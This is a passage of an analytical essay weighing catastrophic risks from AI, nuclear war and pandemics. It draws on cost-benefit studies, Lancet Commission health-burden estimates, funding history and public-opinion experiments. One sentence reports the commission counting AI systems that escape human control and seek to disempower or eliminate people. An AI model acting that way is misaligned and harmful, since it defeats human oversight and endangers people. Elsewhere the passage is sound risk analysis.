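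The calculations also leave out existential outcomes of AI that kill few people, such as a permanent dictatorship. A 0.5% chance of one would raise the break-even point to about 37%, and a chance above 1.87% would rank AI first whatever the value of L. Grilo reports that forecasters on Metaculus thought an AI dystopia about five times as likely by 2050 as an AI takeover that wipes people out. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by five gives 1.9%, just above the 1.87% threshold, though such a dystopia might not be permanent.

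Nuclear wars that kill less than a tenth of humanity are also missing, and including them could move the answer the other way. If such a war had a 20% chance of happening by 2100 and reduced humanity's prospects by 1% through lost cooperation or a worse balance of power, it would add 0.2 percentage points to the nuclear total. The break-even point for larger disasters would then fall from 14% to about 5%.

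## Cost-benefit studies, health-burden estimates and funding

A government can decide how much to spend on preventing these disasters without settling how much they would damage the far future. It can estimate how many of its own citizens a policy would save, and compare the cost with what it already pays to save lives on the roads. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley do this for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They advise longtermists not to ask governments for policies based on the value of future generations. Many voters don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed, and a government that did accept it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive in return for tiny reductions in risk.

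### What American lives alone would justify

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than the forecasters' 10%. For the next 100 years they use Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

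Spread evenly over the century, the risk is about 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. Shulman and Thornley estimate that this is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%, which is 50 times his estimate of the existential risk from one. AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war by his existential estimates, but only twice as dangerous on the figures used here. AI still ranks higher, although a small change in either figure could reverse the order.

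Shulman and Thornley call the 17% a minimum, which seems too strong. Ord's 10% for AI covers every existential catastrophe, including a takeover that leaves most people alive. The calculation also assumes that any full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Shulman himself expects fewer deaths, though still billions, and if the Los Alamos scientists are right about soot, many such wars would kill fewer than 5 billion. However, an engineered pandemic could kill 5 billion people without being an existential catastrophe, and Ord's 3% leaves those pandemics out.

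The chapter then proposes a package of policies for the decade.

| Policy | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic measures from the Biden administration's 2023 budget, such as prototype vaccines and better masks | $176.4 billion |
| A network that checks US waterways and sewage for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Nuclear measures, such as taking missiles off high alert | Up to $10 billion |
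| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |

The itemised spending totals $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion to be cautious. Almost 94% of the itemised amount is for preventing pandemics, so the programme is mainly biosecurity, with some nuclear and AI work added.

They suppose the package cuts the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying that by 5/9 and by 330 million Americans gives about 181,500 American lives saved in expectation, at a cost of $2.2 million each.

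US agencies regularly pay more than that. They use the value of a statistical life, which is estimated from what people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, or the extra wages they demand to accept a slightly higher risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

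To make the test harder, Shulman and Thornley use the $7 million figure, which values the lives at $1.27 trillion. They also assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later, and they discount that benefit at 7% a year:

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test even on deliberately unfavorable assumptions. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone, roughly $517 billion, exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that reduction, the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

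### How much rests on a tenth of a percentage point

Nobody has measured the 0.1-percentage-point reduction. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This thought experiment gives little reason to believe the number, though it does clarify what the number means.

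On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. That is only a thirtieth of the 1.85% they start with, and $400 billion could plausibly achieve it. But someone who put the decade's risk at 0.1% would need the package to remove about three-fifths of it, which is much less plausible. Superforecasters gave even disasters that kill a tenth of humanity only a 9% chance by 2100.

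The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on the guess. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, and the measures cost about $30 billion a year. If such pandemics happen about once a century, the measures would have to prevent only one in five. Because this argument is based on an event that has happened, it would persuade even someone who dismisses talk of extinction.

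Analysts can't use history in the same way for AI or a large nuclear war, but the proposed spending on each is so small that even a slight reduction in risk would justify it. On the cautious assumptions above, $10 billion is worth spending if it reduces the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The main doubt is whether the policies would help at all. Shulman and Thornley concede that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures, and a policy that accidentally made war more likely would not be worth funding, however little it cost.

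The result also depends on the choice of official standard for valuing a year of good-quality life. At $100,000 a year, the chapter's estimate of the benefit is about $412 billion, just above the cost. American health researchers often cite a threshold of $50,000, at which the package would fail the cost-benefit test unless it reduced the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley reply that this threshold dates from the 1990s and that inflation and growth alone would have taken it past $100,000.

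The basic calculation avoids undervaluing living people in favour of the unborn, but it gives foreigners no weight and so ignores most people alive today. It would count hardly any of the people who starved after a war between India and Pakistan. Shulman and Thornley see a case for counting people abroad, and point out that the US government already does so when it estimates the harm from carbon emissions. They also show that a $1 trillion policy that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but that several countries could share the cost and all gain more than they paid. Counting foreigners and disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people would strengthen the case for the package.

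### Where longtermists would still spend differently

Shulman and Thornley claim that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that put the far future first. Both governments would fund the cheapest ways to reduce the risk from AI and pathogens, because these also save present lives at a reasonable price, and any further spending would achieve less and less.

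It achieves less partly because the policies overlap. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The risk is therefore 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and a pathogen-detection network would halve the second. Either policy alone cuts the risk by half a percentage point, but whichever is adopted second cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

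The reasoning is sensible, but "almost as much" is not a measured result. The supporting graph places policies by lives saved and existential risk reduced per dollar, and Shulman and Thornley say the positions are provisional and not to scale. The claim also depends on cheap measures being enough for AI. If safety research and light regulation did little, and only a long and costly delay in developing the technology worked, the two governments might behave very differently. According to the chapter, a longtermist government would, at great expense to its citizens, slow dangerous technologies and build sealed colonies whose residents would train to restart civilisation, and it would cut pensions and medical care to pay for these measures.

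The two approaches disagree most clearly about refuges, which are shelters designed to let a small group survive and rebuild. Refuges would save too few people to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but they might make a big difference to humanity's long-run prospects. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the government spend as much on them as citizens are willing to pay. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, the annual total would be $1.65 billion. As a precedent, the US Justice Department has counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

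Nuclear policy is the more important disagreement for this comparison. Work on nuclear risk is a cost-effective way to save people now alive but a less effective way to prevent existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley think a longtermist government with a fixed budget would probably move some money from nuclear work to AI and pandemic projects that fail a cost-benefit test. Some people would then die in nuclear wars that the original budget would have prevented. The critics fear this reallocation, and here two writers sympathetic to longtermism say longtermism would lead to it.

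Shulman and Thornley also think that moving money from the nuclear budget to AI and pandemic projects would reduce existential risk only slightly, because the best of those projects would already be funded. Longtermists would therefore lose little by leaving the nuclear budget alone, and the indirect effects of a nuclear war give them another reason to do so. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to accept the cost-benefit limit in private lobbying as well as in public, partly out of respect for what their fellow citizens want.

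### The Lancet Commission's seventeen threats

In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* compared nuclear war and AI with ordinary causes of ill health. Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, and Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, led the 35-member commission. It considered hundreds of possible threats in 204 countries and territories and narrowed them to 17.

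The commission measured harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. According to Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026), a threat made the list if the commission expected it to cause more than a billion DALYs by 2100 on current trends, or if it could cause human extinction. By comparison, COVID-19 caused about 500 million.

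The commission judged only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI able to cause extinction this century. The other 15 threats are air pollution, drug-resistant infections, childhood malnutrition, climate change, falling health aid, conventional war, heavy drinking, high blood pressure, income inequality, low education, natural pandemics, obesity, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing. Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that the commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely to strike by 2100. It also left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger.

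Natural pandemics are the only ones with their own entry. Engineered pathogens are listed under AI, as something a malicious user might make with its help, so the list has no separate figure for the biological danger that many effective altruists rank second. The AI category also covers much more than malicious use. The passages of the report quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* include AI systems that escape human control and seek to disempower or eliminate people. Nuclear weapons under AI control appear in the discussion of both threats.

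The Lancet Commission's evidence that AI could cause extinction isn't new either. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces the commission's odds, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists, to the 2022 tournament. The tournament and the commission are therefore not independent sources for those odds, since both report the same people's forecasts.

### Why obesity comes out on top

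Press reports give these estimates of the healthy years that action could save between 2025 and 2100.

| Threat | Avoidable DALYs |
|---|---|
| Obesity, with poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 billion |
| Low education | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict and famine | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

Obesity's burden is more than twice that of either threat that could end humanity. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* describes AI's 10.4 billion as about the same as obesity's burden, but this doesn't fit the 23.1 billion that Dockrill reports and Anderson rounds to 23 billion. *Dall'obesità alla guerra nucleare*, an Italian blog post on beppegrillo.it and the source here for the education and inequality figures, gives a range of 19.5 to 26.9 billion for obesity,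 and even the low end is nearly twice the AI figure.

The commission says, with good reason, that the numbers are not a ranking. Each number is the gap between the best and worst plausible futures the commission modelled for that threat, so it depends heavily on which futures the modellers considered plausible. A more ambitious best case for obesity, with cheap and effective drugs for everyone, would raise obesity's number without making anybody less healthy today.

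The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* reports that the climate figure compares 1.8°C of warming with 4.4°C and counts harm from causes such as extreme heat and air pollution. The figure doesn't yet include effects such as migration, and it stops at 2100, before much of the damage would occur. The nuclear figure includes worldwide famine. The fivefold gap between the two figures may result as much from what the modellers counted as from differences between the dangers themselves.

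Probability affects the comparison even more. Obesity already exists, so its estimate covers 75 years of harm, some of which is certain. The Tribune reports that the nuclear and AI estimates account for how unlikely the events are. Action on nuclear conflict could avert 133 million deaths, the number expected from a 2.5% chance of the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, if all 5.3 billion people left without food died. A reader who compares 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict with 23.1 billion for obesity might think a nuclear war would be less harmful than obesity, when it would be many times worse.

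The DALY also limits how much extinction can count. If people now alive have an average of 50 healthy years left, killing all eight billion would cause 400 billion DALYs. People who would have been born later add nothing, because someone who never exists can't lose a healthy year. On this measure, AI could match obesity only if policy could remove about a 6% chance of extinction. The AI experts' 3% comes to 12 billion DALYs and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 1.5 billion. The commission's 10.4 billion is close to the experts' figure, so using the superforecasters' figure instead would probably put AI well below nuclear war on this list.

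Dockrill reports that more schooling reduces the expected burden of disease partly by slowing population growth. The commission's method ignores people who are never born, so it counts the fewer illnesses in a smaller population as a gain in health. A longtermist who counts future lives in full would see those missing births as a loss. The commission's approach is still reasonable for a health ministry, which needs to know how much disease to expect, but its assumption about population is nearly the opposite of Parfit's.

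CNN notes that the AI figure is theoretical, because no global malicious AI event has happened, whereas the obesity figure is based on a great deal of data. The AI figure is therefore less reliable, even though both are in the same units. The figures also can't be added together, because if a person has obesity, high blood pressure and a low income, the commission would count the same lost years under all three.

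The DALY figures don't include the cost of acting, which a government would need to know before prioritising obesity over AI. If, for example, the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley propose for AI safety removed 1% of the commission's avoidable burden, it would save 104 million healthy years at less than $100 each, which few health programmes can match. But it is much easier to find out whether an obesity programme works than whether AI safety spending does.

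### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

Effective altruists have a standard way to combine the size of a problem with the cost of working on it. 80,000 Hours used it for years to rank problems for people choosing careers. It asks about a problem's scale, its neglectedness and its solvability, meaning how much progress extra resources would bring. Written as a formula, the good done by an extra dollar is the product of

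- the good done by solving 1% of the problem,
- the percentage of the problem solved by increasing its resources by 1%, and
- the percentage increase in resources that one dollar brings.

The units cancel, so the formula is true by definition. It helps only if someone can estimate the three terms. The last only requires dividing by what the world already spends.

80,000 Hours puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.01%, a thousandth of Ord's figure for AI. It has estimated that $1 billion to $10 billion a year is spent on reducing nuclear risk, after adjusting for how well the money suits the problem. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risks from AI at under $100 million a year. On these estimates, AI risk is at least ten times as neglected. If the two problems are equally solvable, a dollar spent on AI risk therefore reduces existential risk at least 10,000 times as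 much as a dollar spent on nuclear risk.

For someone who cares only about large numbers of deaths among people alive now, Shulman and Thornley's probabilities make the AI problem only twice as large. A dollar spent on AI still does at least 20 times as much good, but nearly all of that advantage comes from AI being more neglected. The moral disagreement changes the ratio by a factor of 500, but the recommendation stays the same.

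The neglectedness term can go out of date quickly. The figure for AI relies on estimates from around 2020, when Ord thought the world spent between $10 million and $50 million a year on the problem. AI companies now employ large safety teams. If the relevant spending has reached $1 billion a year, AI loses its tenfold advantage over the low estimate for nuclear work. For someone who counts only living people, the remaining ratio is two to one, which is well within the uncertainty of the forecasts.

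The comparison also depends on whether government spending is counted. Governments pay for most nuclear security, including guards, inspectors and secure storage, but they don't usually pay people to criticise their own war plans. Private donors fund that criticism, but they give nuclear policy only a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Suppose they give $40 million to this work and $160 million to AI safety. If only private money counts, nuclear work is four times as neglected, and for someone who cares about present deaths, an extra dollar does twice as much good in nuclear work as in AI safety. A donor could reasonably count either way, depending on whether governments already fund what the donor wants.

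Biosecurity gets far more public money than AI safety. Shulman and Thornley cite US biosecurity spending of about $3 billion in 2019, at least 30 times their upper estimate of AI safety spending worldwide. But they consider much of it badly suited to the most extreme biological threats. If only a tenth of it helps with those, the ratio falls to about three to one. COVID-19 brought in little new money. A US pandemic bill proposed in 2022 included only about $2 billion in new spending, and Congress dropped another $2.7 billion when it turned President Biden's main spending bill into the Inflation Reduction Act.

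Solvability is the hardest term to estimate. In the 2024 study of nuclear forecasts, experts estimated how much particular policies would reduce the risk, but people disagree about whether current research would help at all to control a much more capable AI system. A solvability score close to zero would cancel any advantage in scale or neglectedness, so the case for AI work depends on a judgement that has little to do with how many people the technology might kill.

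In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would shift its focus to helping people make the arrival of highly capable AI go well, because it thought such systems might come soon. It kept its older advice on other problems available, but someone undecided between working on AI and on nuclear risk would now find more help there with entering AI. The shift can make sense even to someone who cares only about people alive today, if they also expect highly capable AI soon, because work on AI may have to happen within a few years to be useful, while nuclear weapons will probably still exist afterwards.

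### Did the nuclear money leave because of extinction?

Philanthropic funding for nuclear policy has shrunk, but concern about extinction did not cause the largest withdrawal. Critics sometimes cite the decline as proof that this concern takes money from other dangers.

The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, was for years the biggest private funder of nuclear policy work. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field after a last round of grants. It had treated nuclear risk as one of its "big bets", large programmes with a time limit, and an outside evaluation had found no clear path to its main goal, tighter international control of the material that can be used in bombs. MacArthur, which isn't an effective altruist organisation, seems to have judged the problem too hard to solve on its schedule. It didn't say that nuclear war was too unlikely to kill everyone.

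FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. That February, his foundation had opened a Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and it had planned to give away at least $100 million in the first year. The fund focused mainly on AI and pandemics, so those fields lost the most. Nuclear groups lost a potential donor just as MacArthur was leaving the field. The bankruptcy shows the danger of a field relying on one rich donor, but it is not evidence of anyone's priorities.

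Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is a better test because it had enough money to replace MacArthur as a nuclear funder. By about 2015 it had chosen biosecurity and advanced AI as its main areas of catastrophic risk. MacArthur, a large funder, was still paying for nuclear work then, which was a fair reason for Open Philanthropy to look elsewhere. Apart from some grants for nuclear winter research, Open Philanthropy had never funded the nuclear field, so its choice can't have taken its money out of the field.

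After 2021 the neglectedness argument for staying out of nuclear funding was much weaker, but Open Philanthropy still didn't make nuclear weapons a third main area. The critics have a better case here. A funder that ranks problems by existential risk, and accepts estimates like 0.01%, will see little reason to fill even a large gap in nuclear funding. Other explanations are possible, such as a lack of specialist staff or doubts about what private groups can achieve with presidents and generals, but the ranking very likely played some part.

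Other people in the movement did respond. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and has close ties to effective altruism, set up a fund for nuclear weapons policy and hired Carl Robichaud, who had managed nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Founders Pledge published Ruhl's guide for donors. These groups probably care about more than extinction, since their own community's estimates put the extinction risk from nuclear weapons far below that from AI. But Ruhl steers donors towards preventing the largest wars, so the new money won't necessarily go where MacArthur's did. A group working on smaller risks, such as the theft of nuclear material, may have lost its old funder without appealing to the new ones.

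## What surveys and experiments show about readers

Talk of extinction from AI could make readers care less about nuclear war and pandemics, even if funding stayed the same. Most critics who call this talk a distraction mean that it distracts from AI's present harms, but some object more broadly. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people debate large risks in public, quotes a 2023 Washington Post article in which critics say that people worried about AI obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". Researchers have partly tested whether readers respond this way.

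### How the public answers Parfit

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's comparison to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then chose which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Schubert and colleagues count anyone who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

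Some participants read a version in which the victims were zebras, or one in which the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. Others read the original with a reminder about the long-term future, or with a promise that the future would be wonderful. A separate group of 71 people, recruited partly through an effective altruism newsletter, had named existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

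| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him, and his own wording would probably have won even less support, because its first catastrophe kills 99% of people, 99 times as many as the further step to extinction. Schubert and colleagues lowered the figure to 80% to make recovery more believable, so their first catastrophe kills only four times as many as the further step.

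The reminder was that humanity could still have a long future if some people survived, but would have none if it went extinct. It roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people tend to neglect long-term consequences unless someone mentions them. That seems right, although participants may also have guessed from the reminder which answer the researchers expected. Half of the British participants and three-fifths of the Americans still disagreed with Parfit just after reading his main premise.

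Most participants found extinction uniquely bad when told the future would be wonderful, but that scenario made assumptions very favorable to the longtermist view. Participants read that after the 80% catastrophe humanity would recover to its original size and live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. In the terms used earlier, the lasting-loss share was zero. No version described survivors who failed to rebuild or rebuilt something worse, so the experiment can't show how many people would still find extinction uniquely bad if they doubted the recovery.

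The percentages also leave out everyone who gave a different ranking at the start, and more people did so after reading the reminder than after reading the original. This makes little difference, since the reminder still raises the British share from 19% to 39% when those people are included.

The zebra and sterility versions were meant to reduce people's focus on immediate suffering. In both, more participants found extinction uniquely bad, though the American result for sterility fell just short of statistical significance. So people who reject Parfit's ranking seem to do so partly because they feel for the victims, as the critics would hope. But the experiment doesn't show that thinking about the far future weakens this feeling. After the reminder, extinction may have seemed worse, or the deaths of 80% of people may have seemed less bad. Only the second would support the critics, and because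 participants were asked which difference was greater, their answers fit either explanation.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans how much priority they would give to preventing extinction. It ranked sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. The respondents didn't think extinction was especially unlikely, giving a median estimate of 5% within 100 years. The wording of the question mattered a lot. In another American sample, which wasn't asked to compare extinction with other issues, 63% agreed that reducing its risk should be society's "very highest priority".

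Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. This lowered the median probability of extinction they required before making its prevention the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. Their preferences between preventing extinction and spending on healthcare, education and other current problems hardly changed. In a second experiment, a 10–15 minute lesson on multiplying the chance of an event by its stakes didn't change those preferences either.

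These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to persuade the public with expected-value arguments, but they also count against the idea that thinking about extinction easily draws people away from ordinary problems. They don't settle the matter for nuclear war or pandemics, because the questions listed both alongside AI as possible causes of extinction. Coleman and colleagues suggest that future studies compare preventing extinction with preventing catastrophes that people survive, which is the comparison the critics need.

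### Headlines about AI doom

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of whether one kind of worry about AI distracts from another. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

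Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms (such as bias, misinformation and job losses) or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

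The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. A distraction effect would appear as a negative number in the last three rows.

| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
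| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only fall was 0.42 points, in the second experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so they would expect three or four to pass the usual significance test by chance even if none were true. After they adjusted for this, the fall narrowly missed significance. The third experiment was larger and found no fall. Its margin of error, worked out from the reported significance level, is about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than 0.2 points is unlikely. Averaging the two experiments gives a fall of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if it were real.

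Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Reading about existential risks made them think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they still worried about bias and lost jobs. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, which assumes that readers can worry only so much about AI, so worrying about extinction leaves them less worried about other harms.

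Hoes and Gilardi's experiment is much weaker evidence about nuclear war and pandemics, because learning that AI might kill everyone gives readers an obvious reason to worry about AI's other harms but not about those risks. Hoes and Gilardi did ask how important other societal issues were, but their article concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact, all for AI. They also measured attitudes after a single set of headlines, and someone who reads such articles every week for years might react differently. Survey answers don't show what editors will print or what parliaments will fund.

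### What the public puts first

Polls can show how people rank the three dangers, but not why. YouGov asked 1,128 American adults on 14–16 August 2025 which causes were "the most likely to cause human extinction", letting them choose up to three (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It asked 1,101 adults the same question on 25–27 September (*The Rapture*, 2025). In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), British adults named the three most likely causes over the next 100 years without seeing a list.

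| Poll | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | 42% | 58% | 37% | 9% |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | 55% | 34% | 26% | 16% |
| YouGov, US, September 2025 | 51% | 35% | 26% | 12% |

(The British figure for nuclear war includes other weapons of mass destruction.)

Toby Ord ranks AI first, engineered pandemics second and nuclear war last, and the public ranks them in the opposite order. The polls asked what is most likely to cause extinction, not which disaster matters most, so they don't show that the public agrees with the critics. Someone who cared only about extinction could give the same answers. The public and the extinction-focused writers disagree here about the facts, and the public is probably wrong about nuclear war, since even the more pessimistic climate scientists expect survivors. Some people may also have taken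 "extinction" to mean any enormous disaster.

The polls suggest that Americans still worried about nuclear war after two years of warnings about AI. In April 2023, YouGov found that 66% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and 53% about a pandemic doing so, while AI came fifth of nine causes. Nuclear war still led in 2025, although Democrats chose climate change just as often in the August poll. But the 2023 and 2025 questions were different, so the polls can't show whether concern rose or fell. When people could choose only three dangers, anyone who had already picked three also had to drop one to add AI.

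Questions about fear in general give a different order. In spring 2026, Chapman University asked Americans in its annual survey how afraid they were of many things. According to a 2026 article in Kishor Alo, a Bangladeshi magazine, 58.0% feared US involvement in another world war, 51.9% AI harming the political process, 49.7% AI harming the economy, and 48.2% biological warfare. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) adds that Iran using nuclear weapons was among the top 25 fears.

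AI therefore ranks above biological weapons in this survey because of concerns about elections and the economy, not extinction. The emphasis was the same in a YouGov poll taken from 31 March to 2 April 2026, in which 45% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 76% for AI replacing human jobs and 81% for misleading fake video and audio.

Believing in a risk of extinction also doesn't seem to make AI a political priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters listed AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction didn't list it. "Don't care" is harsh, since these people may simply doubt that their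 vote can do anything about the risk. Still, so few voters put AI near the top that it can't be displacing much else at elections.

That poll came before the public warnings of September 2026. A Politico survey of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a 16–18 September survey in which most Americans worried that AI would harm people by acting on its own, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Both results cover only AI, so they don't show whether the warnings lowered concern about nuclear war or pandemics. Repeating YouGov's 2023 question about concern would give a rough answer.

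### What the complaint still has to show

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument in two steps. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

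The argument most often fails in its causal claim. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention gained by one subject is always lost by another. They point out that California's governor signed laws against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks. They accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data, for example, might do little to prevent extinction.

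One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk from AI. The paper's evidence has a gap much like the one in the critics' evidence. The Californian laws show that politicians still act on present harms, but not whether they would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

For nuclear war and pandemics, the complaint would need similar evidence that attention to them fell, that talk of AI extinction caused the fall, and that the lost attention would otherwise have gone to them. An experiment could test part of this by giving some readers an article about AI and extinction and others an article about AI and jobs. A month later, both groups would divide a fixed sum between AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and several ordinary causes. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of reading about extinction from that of reading about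 AI in general. Any extra money for AI would support the complaint only if it was taken from nuclear weapons or pandemics, rather than from ordinary causes such as roads or museums.

News coverage is harder to study. Reporting on nuclear weapons and pandemics also changed after 2023 because of the war in Ukraine and the fading of COVID-19, so researchers couldn't tell from a fall in the number of articles what had caused it. They could compare outlets that covered the risk of extinction from AI heavily with similar outlets that mostly ignored it, though editors who choose the subject may differ in other ways.

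Distraction is most plausible in institutions, because a legislative committee has a limited number of days for hearings, while a reader can worry about three dangers at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Even a clear result from readers wouldn't settle those questions, because funders may rank the risks differently from the public.
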